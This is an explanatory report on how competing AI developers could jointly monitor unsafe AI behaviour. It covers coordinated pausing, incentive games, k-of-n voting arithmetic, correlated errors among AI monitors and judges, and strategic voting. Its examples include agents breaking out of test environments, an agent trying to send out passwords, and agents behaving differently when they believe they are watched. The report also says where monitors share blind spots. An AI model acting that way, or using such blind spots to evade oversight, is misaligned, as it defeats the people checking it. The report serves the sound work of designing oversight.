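# Joint monitoring of unsafe AI behaviour by competing developers: coalitions, voting rules and incentives

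## What a monitoring coalition does and why its members' interests differ

A monitoring coalition is a group of AI developers or monitors that agree to share their detections of unsafe behaviour by AI systems and to act on them under a common rule. Unsafe behaviour includes an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own with software tools) breaking out of its test environment, or a chatbot helping a user plan a cyberattack. No developer sees all such behaviour, because each watches its own models closely but knows its rivals' models mostly from outside. Each also has commercial reasons to keep quiet about what it finds.

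The question became practical after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies plan to set up their own safety standards body without government oversight. In December, companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

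Joint monitoring has four steps: detection, reporting, a joint finding and a response. Suppose a coding agent tries to send a customer's passwords to an outside server, and the developer's log filter catches the attempt. The developer reports this detection to the other members, either directly or through a neutral intermediary, a body outside the competing firms that receives, anonymises or checks their reports. The members examine the logs and reach a joint finding on whether the agent behaved unsafely or merely followed a badly written instruction. If they find that it behaved unsafely, they respond, perhaps by withdrawing the agent, closing the same gap in their own products, or stopping work on similar models. The coalition can err by failing to flag unsafe behaviour (a miss) or by flagging safe behaviour (a false alarm).

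Developers are the obvious members, because they hold the training records and usage logs. They can also test each other's public models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Independent evaluators have no rival model to sell, but they depend on developers for access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants US law to put evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Government institutes could also join and, unlike the other members, could draw on a state's power to compel companies to give access. Cloud providers, which rent out the computers on which many models run, can notice strange network traffic or a sudden jump in computing even if the developer doesn't disclose it. But they get revenue from the companies they would be monitoring, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon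 are both cloud providers and AI developers.

### Coordinated pausing, step by step

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out one concrete design in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, summarises the scheme in five steps:

1. Testers examine frontier models, the most capable of their time, for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of these tests, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models and publishes no related research.
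3. The other developers learn of the failure, stop work on similar models of their own and hold back related research as well.
4. During the pause, researchers analyse the capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only once they reach certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what binds the developers. Under *voluntary pausing*, developers have no commitment or legal duty to pause, so the scheme relies on public pressure. Felstead sees something similar in OpenAI's charter, which says the company would stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start assisting it if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter does not define which projects qualify or how close they must be, so outsiders would have trouble showing that OpenAI had broken its word.

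In a *pausing agreement*, the developers contract with one another to have a third party run the tests, to notify the other parties of a failure, and to pause. It is doubtful whether competition law allows rivals to sign such a contract. With a *mutual auditor*, each developer makes a separate agreement with the same outside auditor, and the developers sign nothing with one another. The auditor tests all their frontier models, and each developer commits to pause when the auditor tells it that a model has failed, whether its own or another developer's. Under *pausing requirements*, laws or regulations impose the pause.

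The contract and the auditor differ in who reports a failure. Under the contract, the developer whose model failed must notify its competitors. That developer is the accused member, meaning the member whose own system or conduct is under judgement. With a mutual auditor, the auditor notifies the competitors instead. This removes one opportunity for the accused member to stay silent, though it might still show the auditor a safer model than the one it uses internally.

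Under coordinated pausing, a failed set of tests triggers the pause without a vote, so the companies make almost no joint findings. This may work for dangerous capabilities, where the tests check whether a model can do a certain thing under test conditions. Conduct is harder to judge, because an agent that appears to have misbehaved may have misread an instruction, and two competent reviewers could interpret the same log differently. Relying on a single tester also means that one false alarm stops work at several companies and one missed problem leaves all of them uninformed. Somebody must also decide which models are "similar" enough to be covered by the pause, and a company about to launch a product has a reason to argue that its own model is not.

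### What pulls the members apart

A developer that reports a fault in its own system bears most of the burden of doing so, while everyone benefits from the warning. This invites free riding, or benefiting from others' monitoring without contributing to it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) analyses the wider problem, in which companies would all prefer careful development but each may gain by being less careful than the rest.

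How much a pause hurts a developer depends largely on what a lead in the race is worth. The first company to build a system can lock in customers and secure scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals. In a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which Askell and colleagues cite, front-runners take more risks when a competitor is close behind. The number of competitors may also matter. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which a more fragmented industry puts more of a fixed pool of resources into speed. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers sometimes do better, since they can learn from the pioneer's research and enter a market with clearer rules. If that holds for AI, a pause would hurt developers less than they fear.

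Liability for damages gives a company a reason to find faults early, but also a reason not to put them in writing, because a plaintiff's lawyer could use the report against it. Amodei's proposals of November 2026 would leave companies liable for harm even when they meet the new safety requirements, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), so honest reporting would not by itself protect a developer. The incentive to find faults is weaker still for very large harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and may therefore give too little weight to disasters that would bankrupt it.

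A reputation for safety has commercial value. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies took more interest in the practice once candidates told them this. A company that wants such a reputation has reason to monitor well, but equally good reason to hide embarrassing results, especially if it searches harder than its rivals and so has more to disclose.

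Even members willing to share reports are cautious about revealing trade secrets. To let others reproduce a fault, a report may need to include prompts, logs and training details, and Askell and colleagues note that developers have legitimate reasons to withhold code tied to proprietary infrastructure. An intermediary can remove names from a report, but removing the proprietary technique as well may make the report unusable.

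Members can also disagree in good faith. Nobody can yet measure the risk of a complex AI system with much confidence, so one developer may regard a strange log entry as grounds for a pause while another regards it as noise. Askell and colleagues point out that a company that thinks the danger is small sees little harm in continuing development, and that its more cautious rivals, expecting this, have less reason to hold back.

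A finding against one developer may also send its customers and recruits to the others, so a member has reason to report its rivals' faults more quickly than its own. Coordinated pausing weakens this motive because the accuser must stop similar work too, but a developer that has fallen behind might welcome a halt for everyone. Even a sincere warning can arouse suspicion about its motive. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's own company was then winning the race.

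None of this requires that companies care only about profit. Askell and colleagues assume this as a kind of worst case, but they do not find it plausible and add that treating companies as mere profit-seekers can help make them so.

### When cooperation pays

Askell and colleagues reduce the decision to a comparison. Let *p* be the probability, in one developer's eyes, that the other will cooperate. Let *a* be its payoff if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects while the other cooperates, and *d* if both defect. Cooperating is then the better choice when

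*p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p*·*c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*.

Each symbol corresponds to one of their five factors. Cooperation is more likely with high trust (a larger *p*), shared upside (a larger *a*), low exposure (a larger *b*, so a lone cooperator loses little), low advantage (a smaller *c*) and shared downside (a smaller *d*). In a monitoring coalition, an intermediary that keeps the reporter's name confidential lowers exposure, and a penalty for concealment lowers the advantage of staying silent.

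Two standard games show how much the payoffs matter. In both, two developers choose whether to share detections or withhold them, and the first number in each cell is Developer 1's payoff. The numbers have no meaning beyond their use in the comparison. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, withholding pays better whatever the other side does, although both would be better off if both shared:

| Prisoner's dilemma | Developer 2 shares | Developer 2 withholds |
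|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 shares** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Developer 1 withholds** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

In a *stag hunt*, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but a hare alone, sharing is the best reply to sharing, and withholding is the best reply to withholding:

| Stag hunt | Developer 2 shares | Developer 2 withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 shares** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Developer 1 withholds** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

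In the stag hunt, sharing is the better choice if a developer thinks the other is more than 50% likely to share. If an intermediary protects the lone reporter, raising its payoff from 0 to 0.5, that threshold falls to one third. The same protection doesn't make sharing the better choice in the prisoner's dilemma, where a developer certain that the other will share still gets 4 for withholding and 3 for sharing. There the coalition has to change the rewards. A penalty of more than 1 for withholding would turn the first table into a stag hunt, and a penalty of more than 2 would make sharing the better choice whatever the other does. Either penalty requires somebody to discover the concealment.

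So it matters which game developers are in, and commentators disagree. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls it a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. On that division, a coalition that only shares warnings faces an easier problem than one whose members must also stop work. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that Katzke and Futerman, and separately Young, call the race between states a trust dilemma, which is another name for the stag hunt.

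*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also deals mainly with states, and shows how a change in beliefs changes the game. Starting from the payoffs in the first table, it lowers the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because such a race makes catastrophe likelier, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring dominance. The paper says that racing then stops being the dominant strategy, but this is only barely true. A state still never does worse by racing, since it gets 3 either way against a restrained rival and 1 instead of 0 against a racing one. The game becomes a true stag hunt only if the payoff for racing alone falls slightly below 3.

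The most careful treatment for companies comes from Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed speed, *g*, as a fraction of top development speed. Once the better firm's capability outruns safety, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, and find two cutoffs:

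- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. Both firms actually prefer a mutual race here, so this is not even a prisoner's dilemma.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, mutual racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, much as in a stag hunt.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, restraint remains an equilibrium and all-out racing does not.

In one example, *g* is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. If the leader slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow. It would have earned 0.3448 if it had never slowed. This small difference is enough to make the leader race.

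These results assume that each firm can see the other's progress. When Fudenberg and Koh let a firm hide new capabilities until it deploys them, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts. Over part of the middle range, restraint survives only if the delay before the rival sees the new capabilities is short enough. With a longer delay, the firms are back in a prisoner's dilemma, where both would do better by holding back together but each gains by cheating. The delay in their model concerns capabilities, and unsafe behaviour may stay hidden for other reasons, but the result suggests that a coalition can change its members' incentives by making hidden conduct visible sooner.

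### Five imaginary developers

As an example, suppose a coalition has five developers, A to E, each with one monitor. Each monitor catches 60% of unsafe behaviour and raises a false alarm on 10% of safe behaviour. All five monitors examine the same episodes, whichever developer's system is involved, and each either flags an episode or does not. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

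A single monitor of this kind is unreliable. If 10 episodes in 100 are unsafe, A's monitor flags 6 of them and misses 4, and it also flags 9 of the 90 safe ones, so only 6 of its 15 alarms are right. The monitors of B, C, D and E are each as accurate as A's, but these figures don't determine whether the five monitors make errors on the same episodes or on different ones. A member can also misreport its monitor's result. If E's system is being judged, E is the accused member, and it may tell the others that its monitor found nothing when the monitor in fact raised the alarm.

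## How combining detections changes what is caught

Suppose that developers A to E are all honest, meaning that none of them withholds a detection or votes against its own evidence. The coalition still has to decide how many flags it needs for a joint finding. Under a *k-of-n rule*, at least *k* of the *n* members must agree. A higher *k* means fewer false alarms but more missed unsafe behaviour.

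### The arithmetic of k-of-n rules

The simplest calculation assumes that the monitors err independently. Among unsafe cases, one monitor's result then gives no hint of another's, and the same holds among safe cases. If each monitor flags a case with probability *p*, the probability of at least *k* flags is

P(at least *k* flags) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) · *p*ʲ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over *j* from *k* to *n*.

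C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* of the *n* monitors raise a flag. Each of the five monitors catches an unsafe case with probability 0.6, so all five miss it with probability 0.4⁵, or 1.0%, and exactly one catches it with probability 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴, or 7.7%. At least two monitors raise a flag in the remaining 91.3% of unsafe cases. The same formula with *p* = 0.1 gives the probability of false alarms on safe cases.

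| Flags needed | Unsafe cases caught | Safe cases flagged | Share of findings that are right, if 5% of cases are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.0% | 41.0% | 11% |
| 2 of 5 | 91.3% | 8.1% | 37% |
| 3 of 5 | 68.3% | 0.9% | 81% |
| 4 of 5 | 33.7% | 0.05% | 97% |
| 5 of 5 | 7.8% | 0.001% | over 99% |

A single monitor catches 60% of unsafe cases and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Pooling five monitors and requiring either two or three of them to flag a case reduces both misses and false alarms. Requiring all five to flag it misses more than nine in ten unsafe cases, because one monitor's miss blocks the finding.

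Adding members helps only if *k* rises too. With ten monitors of the same quality, a two-flag rule catches nearly everything but flags 26% of safe cases. A four-of-ten rule catches 94.5% of unsafe cases and flags 1.3% of safe ones, better than a two-of-five rule in both respects. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 rests on the same logic. If voters are independent and each is right more often than not, a large enough majority is almost certain to be right.

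The figures in the table also depend on all five monitors examining every case. If only A and B have the logs of an episode, both must flag it to satisfy a two-of-five rule. The rule then catches just 36% of such episodes, so sharing the evidence matters as much as sharing the verdicts.

### When most cases are safe

The last column of the table depends on the *base rate*, the share of examined cases that really are unsafe. At a base rate of 5%, 50 of every 1,000 cases are unsafe and 950 are safe. The two-of-five rule catches about 46 of the 50 but also flags about 77 of the 950, so only 46 of its 123 findings are right. The three-of-five rule catches 34 unsafe cases and wrongly flags 8 safe ones. If only 1% of cases were unsafe, even the three-of-five rule's findings would be wrong more often than right.

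Logs of ordinary use probably contain a much smaller share of unsafe behaviour than that. A coalition can raise the base rate by examining only the cases flagged by a first filter that takes little compute, but it then never sees the unsafe cases the filter missed.

There is no single best *k*. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *Are qualified majority rules special?*, derive the best required majority from the members' ability, the size of the group and the initial bias in favour of the status quo. The five developers show how this works. Each flag multiplies the odds that a case is unsafe by 6 (0.6 divided by 0.1), and each monitor that stays silent multiplies them by 4/9 (0.4 divided by 0.9). With a 5% base rate the odds start at 1 to 19. Exactly two flags bring the probability to 14%, and exactly three bring it to 69%. (The 37% in the table is higher than 14% because it also counts cases with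 three, four or five flags.)

Acting on a 14% probability makes sense if a miss is more than about six times as harmful as a false alarm. Acting on a single flag makes sense only if a miss is more than about 80 times as harmful. A coalition might therefore require two flags before its members look more closely and three before anyone stops work.

### Shared blind spots

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the monitors detect cases independently. Suppose instead that all five search for known patterns of attack, and that 20% of unsafe cases follow no known pattern, so every monitor misses them. To catch 60% overall, each monitor must catch 75% of the rest. The two-of-five rule then catches 98% of the cases that the monitors can detect, which is about 79% of all unsafe cases, compared with 91% under independence. Adding more members with the same blind spot would not raise the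 figure above 80%.

Correlated errors, the mistakes that several monitors make together, hurt some rules more than others. With this blind spot, the three-of-five rule catches 72%, slightly more than the 68% under independence, because the monitors agree more often on cases outside the blind spot. Rules with a low *k* catch less, because they rely on one monitor noticing what the others overlooked.

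Shared false alarms make joint findings less reliable. Suppose all five monitors wrongly flag the same 5% of safe cases, perhaps a kind of legitimate security testing that looks like an attack, while each still flags 10% of safe cases overall. The false-alarm rate under the three-of-five rule then rises from 0.9% to 5.1%. If 5% of all cases are unsafe and the monitors' misses are still independent, about 41% of the rule's findings are correct, down from 81%. Requiring unanimity wouldn't help much, since all five monitors make the same mistakes on those shared cases.

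### How alike AI models' mistakes are

The closest measurements are of AI models answering test questions or judging other models' answers. They apply to a monitoring coalition to the extent that its members use such models to read logs. Human reviewers or network alarms may make quite different errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. It used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. The two models picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% of the time on Helm, compared with 13% and 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture,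 agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and architectures differed.

This measure doesn't quite fit a monitor that either flags a case or does not. Such a monitor has only one way to be wrong, so what matters is whether two monitors go wrong on the same cases. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, come closer. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of yes-or-no questions by chance alone. Their metric, CAPA, removes this chance agreement:

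CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A similarity score of 0 means that two models agree no more often than independent models with the same accuracies would. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise. They tested only multiple-choice questions and did not establish why more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

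The same overlap can exist between a monitor and the system it monitors. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers and found, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy, that each judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer it would have given too. If A and B train their systems similarly, B's monitor may approve an action by A's agent for the same bad reason the agent took it.

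Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts correlation into an equivalent number of independent votes:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)·ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If ρ is 0, nine judges count as nine, and if ρ is 1 they count as one. Kohli asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2. At that correlation no number of judges could be worth more than 2.6.

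Kohli's panel was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% for a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates. On the 319 items where all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Part of this gap may come from the task, since people disagree about many such sentences. But even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

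Choosing judges from different companies reduced their average correlation only slightly, from about 0.44 within families to 0.39 across them. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For comparison, the shared blind spot in the five-developer example produces a correlation of 0.375 on unsafe cases, which makes the five monitors equivalent to two independent ones.

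Newer models appear to be more alike. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. The correlation between their errors was 0.56 on 400 general pairs and 0.60 on 300 pairs from a safety dataset, so three judges from competing companies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. On the safety pairs, the judges were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. The samples are small, and the correlation on the general pairs could plausibly be as low as 0.42, but the three would still be equivalent to only 1.6 independent judges.

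Mixing strong and weak models helps in some cases. When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) to six frontier models, the accuracy of the majority vote on the safety pairs rose from 67% to 71%. But on the general pairs, the three frontier judges alone were 93% accurate and the mixed panel was 92% accurate. The weaker models' mistakes were more varied but also more frequent.

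A low measured correlation can also mislead. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues took answer pairs where judges with a shared bias had strongly backed one answer, and reversed the key so that this answer counted as wrong and those judges failed together. The correlation among all ten judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the formula's estimate of how many independent judges they were equivalent to rose from 3.4 to six, even though their majority decisions had become less reliable. A coalition that tracks only the average correlation could miss a group of monitors with a common flaw.

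Studies disagree about whether a panel beats its best member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses AI judges to check product labels for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth only 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every judge in it. The best three-judge jury in *SLMJury* (2026) beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so some model often had the right answer when the majority didn't. This supports a low *k* when a second look is easy, although the vote count alone can't show which dissenter is right.

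Monitors can also share a blind spot because they read the same evidence. Some unsafe behaviour shows up only when two runs are compared, such as an agent behaving differently when it believes it is being watched. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, proves that when safe and unsafe runs produce the same distribution of transcripts, no monitor, however capable, can do better than guessing if it sees only one transcript. Nine AI monitors in Xu's experiments did no better, but improved greatly with a second run and an explicit rule for comparing the two. For A to E, a rerun of the task or a cloud provider's network records may therefore add more than a sixth monitor reading the same log. Developers that rely on the same testing contractor can likewise share a blind spot.

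### Weighting members by skill

So far every flag has counted equally. If some members have better monitors, the coalition should give their flags more weight. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, worked out how much more. As Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, restate the result, a member that is right with probability *p* should get the weight

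*w* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

the logarithm of the odds that it is right. The coalition adds up the weights on each side and goes with the larger total. With natural logarithms, a member that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. One 90% member therefore outvotes four 60% members, whose weights add up to 1.62. A member that is right half the time gets a weight of zero.

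The rule is optimal only if the members err independently, if safe and unsafe cases are equally common, and if the coalition knows each member's accuracy. The coalition can easily account for unequal base rates, and for monitors whose miss rate differs from their false-alarm rate, by multiplying odds as before with different numbers for each member. Suppose A's monitor improves until it catches 90% of unsafe cases and flags 2% of safe ones, while the others stay as they were. At a 5% base rate, a case flagged only by A and one other member then has a 56% probability of being unsafe. A case flagged only by two members other than A has a 4% probability, because A's silence is strong evidence that the case is safe, but a two-of-five rule would treat both cases the same way.

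Estimating accuracy is harder. If a member has judged five cases with known answers and got all five right, the formula gives it infinite weight, so its vote decides every case. Berend and Kontorovich suggest a more cautious weight for short records, the observed accuracy minus one half. A member with 90% accuracy then gets 0.4 and a member with 60% gets 0.1, so four 60% members tie with one 90% member. This guards against a lucky streak but loses some of the benefit of having one excellent monitor. A single accuracy figure may also hide variation, since A's monitor may be good on A's own models and poor on everyone else's.

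Correlated errors also undermine the weights. If B, C and D make the same mistake for the same reason, the formula adds all three weights for one piece of evidence. When Kohli weighted the nine judges by their accuracy measured against the known answers, the panel's score rose from 72.0% to 72.2%.

### Estimating skill without an answer key

Often nobody has the known answers. The members may never establish whether an agent ignored an instruction or misread it, and then they can't simply count how often each monitor was right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced the same problem with patient records and found a way to estimate each observer's error rates without the true answer. Applied to the five developers, the method would go like this:

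1. Make a first guess about each case, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat these guesses as correct, and work out how often each monitor missed unsafe cases and flagged safe ones.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability that each case was unsafe, so that reliable monitors count for more.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, with the probabilities in place of the first guesses, until the numbers settle.

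If A usually agrees with what the others jointly suggest and E often does not, the method gives A more weight. It also estimates the base rate. But the votes alone are not enough to tell which of the two groups of cases is unsafe, because swapping the labels and the error rates fits the votes equally well. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to AI judges, uses the majority vote to decide which group is which. This works only if the majority is usually right.

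The method assumes that the observers err independently once the true answer is fixed. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives reasons to doubt this for AI judges, which have overlapping training data, similar architectures and reused prompts. When B, C and D share a flaw, the method rates them as more skilled because they agree, and rates A and E lower for disagreeing, even when A and E are right. In Kohli's main test it scored 70.7%, slightly worse than a plain majority. Its best result, on a different task, closed about a tenth of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

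A small set of cases with trustworthy answers would help more than a more sophisticated algorithm. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 such cases to measure the judges' shared mistakes and choose a voting method, though that method did only slightly better than a simple majority vote. Members of a monitoring coalition could plant their own safe and unsafe episodes among those they circulate. This would at least show which monitors fail on the same episodes, if the planted episodes resemble the real ones.

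### Estimating what every member missed

Counting votes reveals nothing about incidents that no monitor noticed. *Capture-recapture*, a method that ecologists use to count animals, offers a rough estimate. Suppose A has a list of 20 confirmed incidents and B a list of 15, and 10 incidents appear on both. A found 10 of B's 15, or two thirds. If B's list is a fair sample of everything that happened, A found about two thirds of all incidents, so there were about 30:

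20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

The two lists together contain 25 different incidents, which leaves about 5 that neither developer found. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If the lists had shared 8 incidents instead of 10, the estimated total would have been 38 instead of 30.

The calculation requires the two lists to cover the same systems over the same period, and every incident to have the same chance of appearing on a given list. It also requires that an incident's presence on one list does not affect its chance of being on the other. A shared blind spot breaks this last condition and makes the estimate too low. If neither A nor B can detect 20% of incidents, the estimate of 30 covers only the detectable ones, and the true total is about 38. The two developers would believe they had missed 5 incidents when they had missed 12 or 13.

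Other failures push the estimate up. If A mostly watches its own products and B mostly watches B's, the lists will hardly overlap, even if each is nearly complete for its own products. With only 2 incidents in common, the formula gives 150. False alarms on one list and poor matching also raise the estimate. If an intermediary removes so much detail from the reports that the developers recognise only 6 of the 10 common incidents, the estimate rises from 30 to 50.

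A third list, from C, lets the coalition partly check whether A and B tend to miss the same incidents. Among the incidents on C's list, the coalition can count how many A found, how many B found and how many both missed. The check is partial because incidents that none of the three can detect do not appear on any of the lists.

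## Voting rules for a joint finding

So far the five developers have voted honestly, each voting "unsafe" when its monitor flags an episode and "safe" when it doesn't. Members that care about the result may vote differently. The accused member wants the others to clear it, and a rival may want the accused member's product off the market. Even members that all want the right answer can have reason to vote against their own evidence. In each case, the member is voting strategically, which means it votes for the result it wants, or by what its vote would change, instead of by its own evidence. How much harm strategic voting does depends on the voting rule.

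### What the jury theorem assumes

Condorcet's jury theorem, from the previous section, is the usual argument for majority decisions. In its simplest form, an odd number of voters choose between two answers, and each voter is independently right with the same probability, above one half. Adding more voters makes the majority more likely to be right. On unsafe episodes, each monitor in the example is right 60% of the time. The majority is right 68.3% of the time with five such monitors, 84.6% with 25, and 97.9% with 101.

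The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls the two assumptions about the voters "competence" and "independence". If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, the competence assumption fails, and adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. For example, if each monitor catches only 40% of a subtle kind of unsafe behaviour, a majority vote among five monitors catches 32% of it, and a majority vote among 101 catches about 2%.

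Requiring too high a share of votes causes a similar problem. In a very large coalition of honest members, about 60% would flag an unsafe episode and about 10% would flag a safe one, so any required share between those figures would distinguish unsafe episodes from safe ones. A two-thirds requirement would miss nearly all unsafe behaviour, and recruiting more equally accurate members would make it miss even more.

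Dietrich and Spiekermann, in a chapter also called *Jury Theorems*, argue that competence and independence are in tension. The shared blind spot in the earlier example is a simple case. Across all unsafe episodes, the monitors are competent but not independent. Outside the blind spot they are both competent and independent, but inside it they are always wrong, however many there are. Dietrich and Spiekermann reject the claim that huge groups are infallible but defend the more modest one that larger groups are more reliable.

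### Voting as if one's vote decides

Most proofs of the theorem also assume that everyone votes honestly. Austen-Smith and Banks showed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996) that honest voting need not be rational, even when all voters want the same thing. A vote changes the outcome only when the other votes fall exactly one short of the number the rule requires. A voter who cares about the outcome should therefore ask what is probably true in that situation.

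Suppose that half of the episodes that come to a vote are unsafe, because the coalition votes only after somebody has complained. Suppose also that all five developers want a finding against an episode whenever it is more likely to be unsafe than safe. The rule is unanimity, and A's monitor has found nothing. A can reason as follows:

1. If any other member votes "safe", there will be no finding, whatever A does.
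2. A's vote therefore matters only if B, C, D and E all vote "unsafe".
3. If those four vote honestly, all four of their monitors have flagged the episode.
4. With the same multipliers as before, four flags and A's silent monitor turn even odds into 6⁴ × 4/9, or 576 to 1, that the episode is unsafe.
5. In the only situation where A's vote matters, the episode is almost certainly unsafe. A should vote "unsafe", even though its own monitor found nothing.

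The same calculation for each rule gives the probability that the episode is unsafe when A's vote is decisive:

| Votes needed | A's monitor is silent | A's monitor raised a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 2% | 19% |
| 2 of 5 | 19% | 76% |
| 3 of 5 | 76% | 98% |
| 4 of 5 | 98% | 99.8% |
| 5 of 5 | 99.8% | 99.99% |

Honest voting is A's best choice only if the first figure is below 50% and the second is above 50%. Only the two-of-five rule meets that condition, and it would also produce the fewest errors if members voted honestly. Under the other rules, members have a reason to vote dishonestly to compensate for a badly chosen threshold. At the 5% base rate used earlier, the three-of-five rule would make honest voting rational instead.

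Members who share an aim can sometimes compensate quite well for a bad rule. Under three-of-five, A could always vote "unsafe" while the other four voted honestly. The rule would then work like a two-of-four rule, catching 82.1% of unsafe episodes and flagging 5.2% of safe ones. The coalition would make fewer errors overall than if all five voted honestly, and no member could improve the result by changing only its own behaviour. But A's votes would no longer depend on what its monitor found, so a coalition that estimated its members' skill from past votes, as the Dawid and Skene method does, would badly misjudge A's skill.

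### How unanimity can harm the innocent

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that strategic voting can undo the protection that many people would expect a unanimity rule to give the accused. They would also expect the rule to let more guilty parties go.

A's reasoning applies equally to the other four. But if everyone voted "unsafe" regardless of the evidence, the four other votes would no longer tell A anything, and the third step would fail. The members can settle somewhere in between. A member whose monitor raises a flag always votes "unsafe", and a member whose monitor is silent votes "unsafe" with some probability σ. For this to be an equilibrium, a member with a silent monitor must have no preference between its two votes:

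(4/9) · [(0.6 + 0.4σ) / (0.1 + 0.9σ)]⁴ = 1.

The numerator is the probability that a member votes "unsafe" when the episode is unsafe, and the denominator is the same probability when the episode is safe. The solution is σ ≈ 0.68. Each member then votes "unsafe" on 87% of unsafe episodes and 71% of safe ones, and all five vote "unsafe" on 50% of unsafe episodes and 18% of safe ones.

| Rule and behaviour | Unsafe episodes caught | Safe episodes flagged |
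|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, honest votes | 7.8% | 0.001% |
| Unanimity, strategic votes | 50.4% | 18.3% |
| 2 of 5, honest votes | 91.3% | 8.1% |

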